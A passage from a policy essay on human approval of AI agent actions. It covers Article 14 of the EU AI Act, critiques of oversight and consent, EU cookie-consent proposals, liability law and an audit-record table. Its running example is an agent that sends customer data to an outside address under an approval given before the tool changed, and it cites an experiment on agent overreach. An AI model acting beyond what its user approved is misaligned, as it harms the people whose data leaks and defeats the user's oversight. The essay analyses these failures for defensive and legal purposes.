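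The Act also has a form of re-approval, since a substantial modification to a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Updates to other systems in principle don't require one, so the Act would not have required anyone to ask for approval again when `send_report` gained its destination field.

### Whether people can do what these laws expect

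In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies assign them. Green also argued, more seriously, that the policies then legitimise faulty systems. An agency can justify adopting a questionable algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and blame that person when the check fails. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

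Supporters of oversight can answer that imperfect checks still prevent harm. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action stopped 60% of the overreach that would otherwise have gone ahead. Supporters can also point out that Article 14 requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence. Green's best response is that before an agency uses a system, it should have to show evidence that people can do the job it gives them, and the public should be able to review that evidence first. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people can't easily escape, but the same requirement could reasonably apply to a company that relies on approval clicks as a safeguard.

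Daniel Solove similarly argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even informed and rational people can't manage their privacy one decision at a time. Too many organisations ask for consent, and much of the harm arises later, when someone combines data that seemed harmless separately. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposed that the law treat most consent to data use as a limited permission and impose duties on companies that consent can't remove, such as avoiding unreasonable risks.

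Defenders of consent reply that someone has to decide, and that taking the decision away from people also restricts their freedom. Solove accepts this, which is why he calls the problem a dilemma in his title. A regulator, for example, can't know whether the new address on a report belongs to the company's accountant. Better design also helps, as Hossain and colleagues found when they compared approval prompts.

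But even with the most informative prompt in that experiment, people approved nearly one in four harmful requests. Better wording also doesn't reduce the number of organisations that ask for approval, and the company that designs the prompt often benefits from a "yes". A user's approval is therefore poor evidence that an action was safe, though it is good evidence of what the user wanted if the prompt told them the relevant facts. A law that accepts approval as evidence of safety makes Green's problem worse.

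### Proposals to reduce cookie banners

The EU is deciding how far to use design to fix the way people consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on their devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rules intended to "limit consent fatigue" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). People would set their preference once in the browser, and websites would have to respect it.

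The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that idea. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, deletes the browser signal and instead lists six purposes that need no consent, including security, a site's own audience counts and measuring ads matched only to the page on display. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), refusing would take one click, and a site would then have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) says the wait would follow either a "yes" or a "no".

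Even four months allows a lot of repetition. If someone has a 90% chance of refusing each time, a site that asks every four months for two years asks six times, and the chance of getting at least one "yes" is

**1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%**

With a six-month wait, the site asks four times and the chance falls to 34%. This assumes each answer is independent. If only a refusal starts the wait, the rule also lets a site keep asking people who say "no" until they say "yes".

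The exemptions would remove some harmless prompts. A browser signal would go further by creating a standing refusal that works across websites, though a single setting could be too broad, like a rule that allows every command. A coalition of 19 groups sensibly wants people to be able to give binding signals for each organisation and each purpose, as Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*. The privacy group noyb blames lobbying by Google and the tracking industry for the Council's resistance. Rudl reports that Germany and France had warned of harm to the European economy.

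None of these changes is law. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate a common text with the Council. The Council's version would then give member states 24 months to adopt the cookie rules, so those rules are unlikely to reach most users before 2029.

### Who answers when an approved tool changes

No decided case appears to involve an AI agent that relied on an approval after the approved tool had changed. Article 14 and the FTC's post don't settle who would have to pay for any resulting harm, so the best guidance comes from related areas of law.

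*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of agents must consider. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by its update, so the user's earlier approval would not automatically protect it. But a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a manufacturer could argue that careless approval counts as fault. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so it might help someone whose agent destroyed their family photos, but not a company whose sales report leaked.

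Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank's record that someone used a card or app isn't necessarily enough to show that the customer authorised the payment. A host application that records only "user clicked allow" would have similarly weak evidence of consent.

Companies also can't easily blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer hadn't approved anything, so the case doesn't settle how much a user's approval would shift responsibility away from the company.

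If `send_report` leaked the 42 customer names, the customers would probably claim first against the employer, because it decided to process their data. The employer might then claim against the tool's developer for adding the field without notice, or against the maker of the host application for reusing the old approval. Contracts between them may limit those claims. The outcome of each dispute could depend on what the user had seen and what changed afterwards.

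### Records that an approval step should keep

Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that it obtained it, and high-risk systems under the AI Act must keep logs. An approval step outside both rules needs much the same records to settle a dispute:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The prompt exactly as displayed, including its buttons and any default | What did the user know? |
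| Who answered, when, and whether a person, a rule or an automated reviewer decided | Who agreed? |
| The tool's full definition, its digest, the server's address and the code version if known | What did the "yes" cover? |
| The limits and expiry date of a standing approval | How far did it extend? |
| Each later call, with its field values, the model's version and the result of the digest check | Did the action match the approval? |
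| Each detected change and any notice or new prompt | Did anyone tell the user? |
| Each refusal or withdrawal, and when it took effect | Did the software obey? |
| Results of seeded tests of the same prompt | Could people realistically have caught the problem? |

The host application should write these records from the calls themselves, not from the agent's account of what it did. The application's maker may be a party to the dispute, so the user or employer should be able to keep a copy that the maker can't alter.

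Logs can also create a privacy problem, because a complete record of every report would store the customer names a second time. The host application should keep sensitive content only where it would be needed to settle a dispute, and delete it after a fixed period. Replacing an email address with a digest doesn't fully hide it, because anyone can compute the digests of likely addresses and look for a match.

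Three entries could be enough to show what happened with `send_report`. On 3 March, the user approved a tool whose only field was the report's text. On 14 September, the server added a destination field, and the host application showed no prompt. On 18 September, the agent entered an outside address and sent the report under the March approval. With those entries, the user could prove that nobody had asked them about sending a report outside the team.
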